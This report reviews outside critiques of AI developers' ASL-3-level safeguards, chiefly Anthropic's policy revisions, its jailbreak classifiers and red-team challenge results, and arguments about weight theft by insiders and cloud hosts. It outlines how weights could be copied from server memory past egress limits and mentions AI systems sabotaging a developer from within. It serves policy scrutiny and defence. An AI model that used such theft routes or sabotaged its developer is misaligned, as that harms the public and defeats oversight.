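# Outside critiques of AI developers' claims to have met ASL-3-level security and misuse safeguards

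## The standards and what developers said about meeting them

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that the American company Anthropic requires for AI models that might substantially help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied it on 22 May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. By the end of August, three other leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. Until then, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, the companies had maintained that their models lacked such capabilities. Their claims of safety now depend on the protections around the models rather than on tests of what the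 models can do.

Researchers, watchdog groups, rival companies and a government have since disputed some of these claims. Most of the disputes are over a developer's formal decision, here called a safeguard determination, that its protections for a model meet the standard its own policy requires. Each developer has its own policy and vocabulary, so this report uses "ASL-3-level" for both ASL-3 itself and roughly comparable requirements elsewhere, such as OpenAI's safeguards for models with "High" capability.

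### Why a dangerous model needs two protections

Most people use a large AI model through its developer's app or through an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. The model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and responses, and close the accounts of people who abuse it.

None of this helps once somebody else has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run it without the screening and retrain it until it no longer refuses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and also warned that protections on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Securing the weights, however, doesn't stop a customer from talking the served model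 into helping. ASL-3 therefore has a Security Standard, which protects the weights from theft, and a Deployment Standard, which protects the served model from misuse.

Both standards belong to a policy that Anthropic first published in September 2023, which links the protections a model needs to what it can do. Version 2.2, in effect from 14 May 2025, governed the Claude Opus 4 decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, requires both ASL-3 standards when a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic compares this help with what the same people could have achieved using the online resources of 2023, and assumes they have funding and up to a year but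 no specialist expertise at the start.

Anthropic must either show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic crosses a separate threshold, which requires the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard.

### The Security Standard and the RAND levels

To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic must find that its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Neither "highly" nor "most" is quantified, and the phrase's meaning depends on a list of attackers.

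The ASL-3 security standard covers threats from hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new chains of attack or by compromising an insider. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic said it left these out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm they could already do.

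The ASL-3 security standard covers threats from basic insiders, employees who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A revision that took effect eight days before the Claude Opus 4 release excludes sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it.

The policy sets four criteria for showing that the security standard has been met. Anthropic must model the threats to its weights. It must follow industry security frameworks and extend them where needed. It must plan to audit the programme and report the findings to management, and it must document how models that run on a partner's systems will meet the same criteria. The second criterion is the broadest, covering access controls, the software supply chain, monitoring and staffing. For staffing, Anthropic expects 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related matters.

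Anthropic described what it had built in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model. It put security staff at 5.2 percent of employees and counted more than 100 new controls. These address six routes of attack: employee devices, the supply chain, physical intrusion, cloud systems, the widening of limited access into greater access, and the final step of getting the data out. Four controls receive a fuller description:

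- Two-party control: an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- Allowlisting: company devices run only approved software.
- Change management: some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and every change to it must carry a cryptographic signature.
- Egress bandwidth limits: a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

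In its announcement, Anthropic singled out the last of these as the most specific to protecting weights. It works because the weights file is so large. In a made-up example, a thief copying one terabyte through a connection limited to ten megabytes a second would need almost 28 hours, during which the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected to lower them over time, until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

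Other developers, and many critics, describe security on a different scale. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that Anthropic's policy lists among the guidance to follow where appropriate. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each names the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target.
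- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means capable states.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

The SL numbers do not match Anthropic's ASL numbers exactly. ASL-2, the baseline that applied to all of Anthropic's earlier models, requires security that can probably thwart "most opportunistic attackers", which is close to SL2. ASL-3 adds protection against organised cybercrime, as SL3 does, but covers only some insiders. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that ASL-4 would protect against theft by states, which AI Lab Watch compared to SL5.

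### The Deployment Standard

The test for the served model is whether Anthropic's measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The test has seven criteria. Anthropic must map the threats, build several layers of defence, and show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. The other criteria cover repairing any breach quickly, monitoring against evidence specified beforehand, rules for trusted users who get reduced safeguards, and models hosted by partners.

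Anthropic argued in a second document, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), that it had met the test. It conceded that the standard had more than one reasonable reading. Under its own "largely qualitative" reading, it had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected readings that would demand protection against every path or defences that never fail, on the ground that a policy with provisions for monitoring and rapid repair already anticipates that attackers will challenge the defences.

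On this reading, the main obstacle has to block universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and it is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a field. After consulting specialists, including people from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Anthropic concluded that making a weapon takes weeks to months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way. Such a person would gain a great deal from a method that works every time without making the model's answers much worse, but little from one that extracts a single answer. The Deployment Standard measures therefore do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning, which is that someone might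 get a good plan from the model in one short session and then carry it out alone. The company had "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis.

The first new layer consists of classifiers, separate models that scan prompts and answers in real time and block those they classify as dangerous. They supplement the main model's own training to refuse. To build the classifiers, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which might be legitimate but relate to the threat, and which are plainly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

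Slower measures back these up. More powerful classifiers check traffic afterwards, when speed no longer matters, for jailbreaks that got through. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic manually vets organisations with a legitimate need and can exempt them from the classifiers. To fix a newly found jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the classifier on them. It expected such fixes to often take one to ten days, but weeks or months if an attack exposed a more basic flaw.

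Much of the evidence for robustness came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. Participants had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. They needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. Their answers tended to contain less useful detail than those of a version of the model trained never to refuse. On the sixth question, for instance, the jailbroken answers scored 6.0 on average for relevant detail, while the unrestricted model's answers scored 9.6. Anthropic noted that much of this gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

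The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those used in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be less robust than the challenge results suggested. In Anthropic's automated tests, a near-final version blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts to apply known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3 percent of a set of attacks that had succeeded in earlier outside testing. A previous system, in which red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours, blocked 93.1 percent of the same set.

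To test the repair process, the company took about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers and split them by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised the share of harmless material blocked on one set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

Based on all this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It also considered other ways of getting sustained help, including privately found jailbreaks, jailbreaks bought on a black market and abuse of a trusted user's exemption, and judged each unlikely. Two of the cases involve stolen weights, and for those the argument relies on the Security Standard.

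### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. It stated that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" because the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further study showed that it fell short of the threshold. The company said it moved early because it wanted the protections ready before it strictly needed them and expected to improve them through use. It also predicted that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

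Anthropic chose which standard to apply as a precaution. Whether it met that standard was a separate decision, made under a procedure in its 2025 policy. For each required safeguard, staff compile a Safeguards Report that documents the measures and argues that they are sufficient. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to see that the company carries out the policy, and they make "the ultimate determination". Internal teams comment on the report. Outside experts may also comment before the decision, which the policy describes as likely for high-stakes questions.

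If the two officers decide to go ahead, they must first share the decision, the report and the comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not require either body to approve the decision. The officers must approve the safeguards again at least once a year. They also decide how to interpret any unintentionally ambiguous wording in the policy until it is next revised. If Anthropic cannot show that it meets the required standard, it must restrict deployment and further scaling, although the officers may approve interim measures that give equal assurance.

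Anthropic committed to publishing summaries of its reports when it deploys a model, notifying a relevant part of the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protections, and commissioning a third-party review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were right.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with an announcement, the activation report, which covers both standards, and a redacted version of the Deployment Safeguards Report. The redactions removed proprietary information, details that might help an attacker, and unfinished analyses. Almost all the supporting material for two of the seven deployment criteria is unpublished. Details of the threat models are "internal only", and Anthropic withheld the documentation on partners' systems for confidentiality. The public account of security is a section of about eight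 pages in the activation report, much of it deliberately brief. The section's closing pages list remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

### What the other developers said

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats. Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, wording that recurs throughout OpenAI's documents.

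Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, was the first OpenAI product to get the High label for biological risk. The label appears in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the product. OpenAI said there that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the dangerous capability and was being cautious, much as Anthropic had done. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated this reasoning almost word for word for gpt-5-thinking, the slower GPT-5 model that handles harder problems.

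The table sets these claims beside those of Google DeepMind and xAI. Quotation marks show a developer's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Model and date of claim | On capability | On protections | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Service "robust to persistent attempts to misuse"; weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | Anthropic |
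| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | "High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain", as a precaution | Safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risks" | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | The same, for gpt-5-thinking | "activating the associated safeguards" | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Might have dangerous CBRN capabilities | Classifiers against misuse; security at SL2, as its own framework recommends | *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* |
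| xAI, Grok 4 (released July, claim August 2025) | Might have dangerous biological and chemical capabilities | "deployed filters" against weapons-related abuse; security sufficient against theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*; METR |

The companies use different standards. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it with that of 2023 tools. Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". xAI's framework requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry.

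The developers also describe security in different terms. Anthropic lists the attackers it means to stop, xAI describes them in a single phrase, and Google DeepMind cites a level on a scale in line with RAND's. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI's framework lists the practices required for High models, including access management, defence in depth, secure development and auditing.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

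Anthropic still uses ASL-3, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the levels now describe existing protections and no longer specify what future models will need. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) presented this third version as a response to more than two years' experience with the old one. In version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic pledges to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. For instance, the classifiers must stay at least as robust as the first ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, but they now base it on a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

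When the four developers made their claims in 2025, the policies behind those claims were voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer identifies models capable of posing a catastrophic risk and how it secures unreleased weights. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is one of the causes it lists. Anthropic handles the statute's requirements in a separate compliance document because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global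 systems.

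## Comparing the written standard before and after revision

Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, so outsiders can check whether the company changed a requirement shortly before announcing that it had met it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, did this on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He pointed out that Anthropic had revised the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before the release so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but objected to weakening the standard at the last minute. He also said Anthropic might have been violating its policy until the revision.

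### The insider footnote

Both versions of the policy list "internal employees" among the groups that ASL-3 security must withstand. A footnote to that term limits the promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed the footnote's wording. Anthropic had used the earlier wording since October 2024, including in version 2.1.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
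|---|---|---|
| Promise | Controls to "mitigate most insider risk" | Controls to "mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Exclusion | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definitions | None | Basic: has no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. Sophisticated: has persistent access or can request time-limited access |
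| Further protection | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

The most important change is the "or" in the new exclusion. The old wording excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Under the new wording, either is enough, and "sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not their skill. In April 2025 the standard therefore covered the threat from a disgruntled engineer with no foreign ties, but by late May it no longer did if the engineer's job involved the weights.

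The two definitions also overlap, because an employee who has no access but could ask for it counts as basic under one and sophisticated under the other. If Anthropic treats such employees as sophisticated, the exclusion could cover much of its technical staff; otherwise, it covers only those who have access at a given moment.

Anthropic did not change the policy's summary, where the test for security is still whether the company is "highly protected against non-state attackers", a category that includes a rogue engineer acting alone. In the policy's version history, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

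### Anthropic's reasons and Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, giving a separate reason for each of the two capabilities that trigger ASL-3 security. For CBRN weapons, it is concerned that many people might get access to an unguarded model, which it considers more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model does not much affect the risk. For models that can automate an entry-level researcher's work, it said the danger is mostly that AI systems will sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing weights.

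Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, but replied that people might steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely while methods for drawing out its abilities improved. Anthropic's reasoning has another problem. The number of employees who could steal a model affects how likely a theft is, but a single theft could give any number of people access to the model. Anthropic can also patch a jailbreak in its own service, but not in a copy that somebody else is running.

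The argument about automated research is weaker. At that threshold Anthropic requires only the Security Standard, which is meant to stop theft. If theft hardly matters there, it is hard to see why Anthropic requires the standard. Greenblatt thought theft matters a great deal, because a hostile or less careful developer could use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

He also questioned whether the excluded group was small. Anthropic had not published a figure or explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers any way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted API, in which case a high fraction of employees might belong to the group. There was a separate dispute over whether "insider" also covers the staff of the cloud companies that host the models.

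Anthropic must still withstand organised cybercrime groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that a company could be highly protected against these groups without also being protected against the employees whose access they would use. The two threats do differ, because Anthropic's two-party control requires a physical security key, which a remote hacker, unlike an employee, usually lacks. But an intruder who controls an authorised employee's machine during a working session has much the same powers as that employee, so the objection holds for at least some attacks.

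Greenblatt's broadest objection was about how long the standard has to last. ASL-3 security must protect every model up to the point where ASL-4 applies. For weapons, that point is a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. For AI research, it is a model that causes "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines using effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the effective compute behind leading models grew about 35-fold a year:

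- 4.2-fold from more computing power
- 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms
- 3-fold from improvements made after the main training

The threshold is two years of growth at 35-fold a year achieved in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold. Greenblatt thought AI might be making research about five times faster before this threshold required ASL-4 security, and that measurements might lag behind. He suggested requiring ASL-4 security at the lower threshold, once a model can replace a junior researcher.

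Another concern was that employees who could steal the weights themselves would have no clear breach to report, because the revised standard no longer requires protection against people like them. Asking how easily they could steal the weights is one of the easiest ways for employees to judge their company's security.

### Whether Anthropic was in compliance before the change

If ASL-3 security is not ready when a model needs it, the interim measures open to Anthropic include moving the weights to an isolated network built for the purpose. If no such measure is adequate, it must delete the weights. Whether Anthropic complied therefore depends on the order of events:

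- **October 2024:** Anthropic adopts the wording that covers most insiders.
- **After February 2025:** having released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decides to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next, most advanced model, whether or not it needs them.
- **31 March:** version 2.1 keeps the wording on insiders.
- **Date unpublished:** Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.
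- **14 May:** version 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders.
- **22 May:** Anthropic releases the model and announces that ASL-3 is in place.

Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would change the old standard if its security already met it. If its security did not meet the standard, and the company reached its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 before 14 May, then it was out of compliance from then until 14 May unless it had interim measures. Anthropic's description of ASL-3 as a precaution does not resolve this, since being unable to rule out the threshold triggers the requirement. However, the early preparation after February was voluntary and did not trigger the requirement.

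Greenblatt listed several ways Anthropic might have complied. It could have met the old standard for a while with measures too disruptive to keep up, and deleted any copies of the weights held outside secure storage. The policy allows this. It requires Anthropic to show such a plan to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but not to the public, so the plan's absence from the activation report is little evidence that there wasn't one. The disruption could have been considerable. Greenblatt's examples of what strict security might involve were an office without internet access and having a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands whenever somebody works directly with the weights. A company could perhaps work this way for a few weeks, but not easily while finishing its most capable model.

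Another possibility is that a late security assessment found a gap, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design for ASL-3 controls, but it did not say when, or whether the suggestions concerned insiders. This explanation works only if the assessment came no later than the conclusion about the model's capabilities. Otherwise, Anthropic would have been out of compliance without knowing it. Greenblatt also thought depending on a last-minute assessment would be bad practice.

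Anthropic might instead have reached its conclusion about the model after 14 May, in which case there was no breach. The published record fits this well enough. The company had been preparing for months, so it could have made the formal decision in the final week without delaying the release. But then, with the launch days away, it would have set the standard's security requirements before deciding that the model needed to meet them. Greenblatt hoped this had not happened, and wrote that delaying the tests until the requirements were weakened would be especially bad.

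He did not list another possible explanation. "Most insider risk" is a loose phrase, and Anthropic may have believed that it already met the old wording and wanted only to make it clearer. Under the policy, Anthropic should aim to clarify such ambiguities in the next update. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had previously "explicitly excluded" only the narrower group, which is consistent with a clarification. But in the rest of the entry, Anthropic argues that the models do not warrant protection against either group of insiders, which is a reason to require less rather than to clarify the requirement.

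Comparing the two versions shows that Anthropic lowered a written requirement and when it did so, but not that it breached the earlier requirement. The date of the capability decision and the Safeguards Report on security would probably settle that question, but Anthropic has published neither. It also does not appear to have publicly answered Greenblatt's compliance argument. In the later dispute over cloud companies, an Anthropic employee cited the May revision as evidence of what the policy covers but did not discuss whether the company had met the earlier version.

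The comparison is even weaker evidence of how secure the weights were. Anthropic had removed an obligation, which it could do without removing any control. Two-party approval and limits on outgoing data also hinder employees with access, even though the standard no longer requires protection against them. Security may well have been better in late May than in March, when the promise was broader. Greenblatt did not think temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. He objected that outsiders had to take compliance on trust, which he expected to matter much more with later models.

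He did not expect Anthropic to break its procedures openly. He thought that if it could not meet a requirement, it would probably interpret the wording loosely or revise it in a way it could defend. The two officers who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve any change after consulting the Trust, but nothing in version 2.2 prevents a change shortly before a release.

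### The promise to define ASL-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely had made a related charge on the day of the release, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely argued that it had now reached ASL-3 without doing so.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. When he asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it, the spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and pointed to the board's approval. After publication, the company added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this reply but noted that the original promise had been more specific. The promise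 also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold, and these were still missing.

He also clarified his account of how openly Anthropic had made the change. The main version history does not mention the dropped promise, but a changelog linked from the same page does. In the entry for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained that capabilities do not fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The company had therefore disclosed the change less than eight weeks before the release, but in a place where few people would look.

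Lovely was right that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise, although by May 2025 the promise was no longer part of the policy. The thresholds that Anthropic cited in its defence address only half of the charge, because they describe when a model would need ASL-4 but not what ASL-4 would require. Version 2.2 contains little about those requirements beyond protection against theft by states and a plan to add more in a future update. This also strengthens Greenblatt's point about how long ASL-3 must last, since Anthropic had not yet specified the standard that was supposed to replace it.

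### What version 3 kept and what it made conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table lists the parts of the policy that concern security and misuse.

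| Capability | What Anthropic will do regardless | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous through using or stealing the model |
| Helps expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
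| Automates or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development work | Security near SL4 against top-tier states, and protection against malicious insiders with the highest access |

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to meet the ASL-4 Security Standard, which includes protection against states, before it could keep a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. This is now a recommendation, as is protection against insiders. The recommended controls would restrict even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers, so Anthropic accepts that insiders become a serious threat as models improve, as Greenblatt had argued. Its own unconditional plan is to search its logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

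The stronger measures become binding in two situations, both involving models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If a single competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development.

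Anthropic's justification is that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if it stopped to build stronger protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

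Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but liked it more after studying it closely. They stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and had weakened only its promises about future ones. Those promises had never been absolute, because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund preferred honesty about such limits to a commitment the company would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be reporting on itself, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that several developers, not only Anthropic, had weakened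 their pledges.

Critics focused on what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government after the first version of the policy came out, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about human extinction from AI, as saying he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

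Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies, which he had hoped would serve as a starting point for regulation. He also accepted that people could easily have believed Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

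An older exchange shows how the impression arose. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the policy was very clear about when the company would pause. When Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, reminded him of this in 2026, Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy said and that its wording had been clear. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages and then edits its privacy policy. He had long argued that no AI company could keep out state hackers and that Anthropic would have to drop that goal before it came due. Karnofsky also now considers the highest levels of security out of reach for the present. He and Habryka disagree more about whether Anthropic should have made the promise than about what is feasible.

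Written standards may still have some effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of the new version, Anthropic credited the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop better classifiers. That is the company's own assessment, but it still uses the classifiers. Anthropic relaxed only requirements that had not yet taken effect: the one on insiders, shortly before it took effect, and those on state attackers.

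Outsiders will find it harder to repeat Greenblatt's comparison because version 3.0 omits the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand and the footnote on insiders. Anthropic says that "specifics may change" and promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports. If it stopped protecting against another group of attackers, the wording of the policy could stay the same. The change would come to light only if Anthropic described it in a report or if an employee who had read the unredacted report objected. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance had access to the unredacted report. Since July 2026, Anthropic has required only that at least 200 employees receive it.

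## Reasoning from where the weights are hosted

The footnote on insiders was central to another dispute in November 2025, this time over people who do not work for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers, which suggests that their data centres hold copies of the weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised to keep the weights safe from these companies and probably could not. He reasoned from the published policy, public information about where Claude is available, and general knowledge of how attackers break into computers, and did not claim to have seen Anthropic's contracts or security arrangements.

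Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, had raised the same problem in a short public note more than two months earlier. Habryka had also sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before publishing it. He published it on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia to host Claude in Microsoft's data centres, after Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expressed concern.

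### The argument and its basis

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 security must withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at companies that host Claude | The policy's list of attackers, and Habryka's reading of its exclusions |
| Claude's weights are in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres | Public lists of the cloud regions that offer Claude; that these sites have no special protection is an inference |
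| A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team physical access to the machines | Inference |
| A competent team with physical access could extract the weights | Inference from general security knowledge and from a paper that Anthropic co-wrote |
| Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment | Follows if the other steps hold |

Anthropic's policy promises to protect against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for the companies that host its models' weights. That promise could still leave out the three host companies if one of the policy's exclusions applied to them.

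One exclusion covers roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on unknown software flaws. Habryka thought it did not apply, because a theft of this kind would have no state behind it and would not need such an attack. He added that a list which included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to about ten. His point about method is weak, because Anthropic's wording excludes groups based on their capabilities, whatever method they use, and Google employs researchers whose job is to find unknown flaws. His point about numbers is better. Both Anthropic employees who answered Habryka relied instead on the exclusion for insiders.

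Habryka had little documentary evidence for the steps about physical access. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic could watch the machines by camera or see access records that the host couldn't alter. An executive who wanted the weights could have those records changed, or have a new copy of Claude sent to a different machine from the one Anthropic expected. The team would then need to copy the weights from the machine's memory, where they must be unencrypted while the model runs. Habryka considered it "extremely difficult" to prevent this once an attacker has unlimited physical access.

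Some of the controls Anthropic describes most fully would do little against such a theft. A cap on outgoing network traffic does not slow somebody who copies the data to a drive plugged into the server. Two-party approval restricts people who request access from Anthropic, which this team would not do.

In a postscript, Habryka went further and said he believed Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He guessed that many attackers without a state's resources could now reach the weights. He cited only Microsoft's reputation as evidence, and wrote that he was "really not confident" of the claim.

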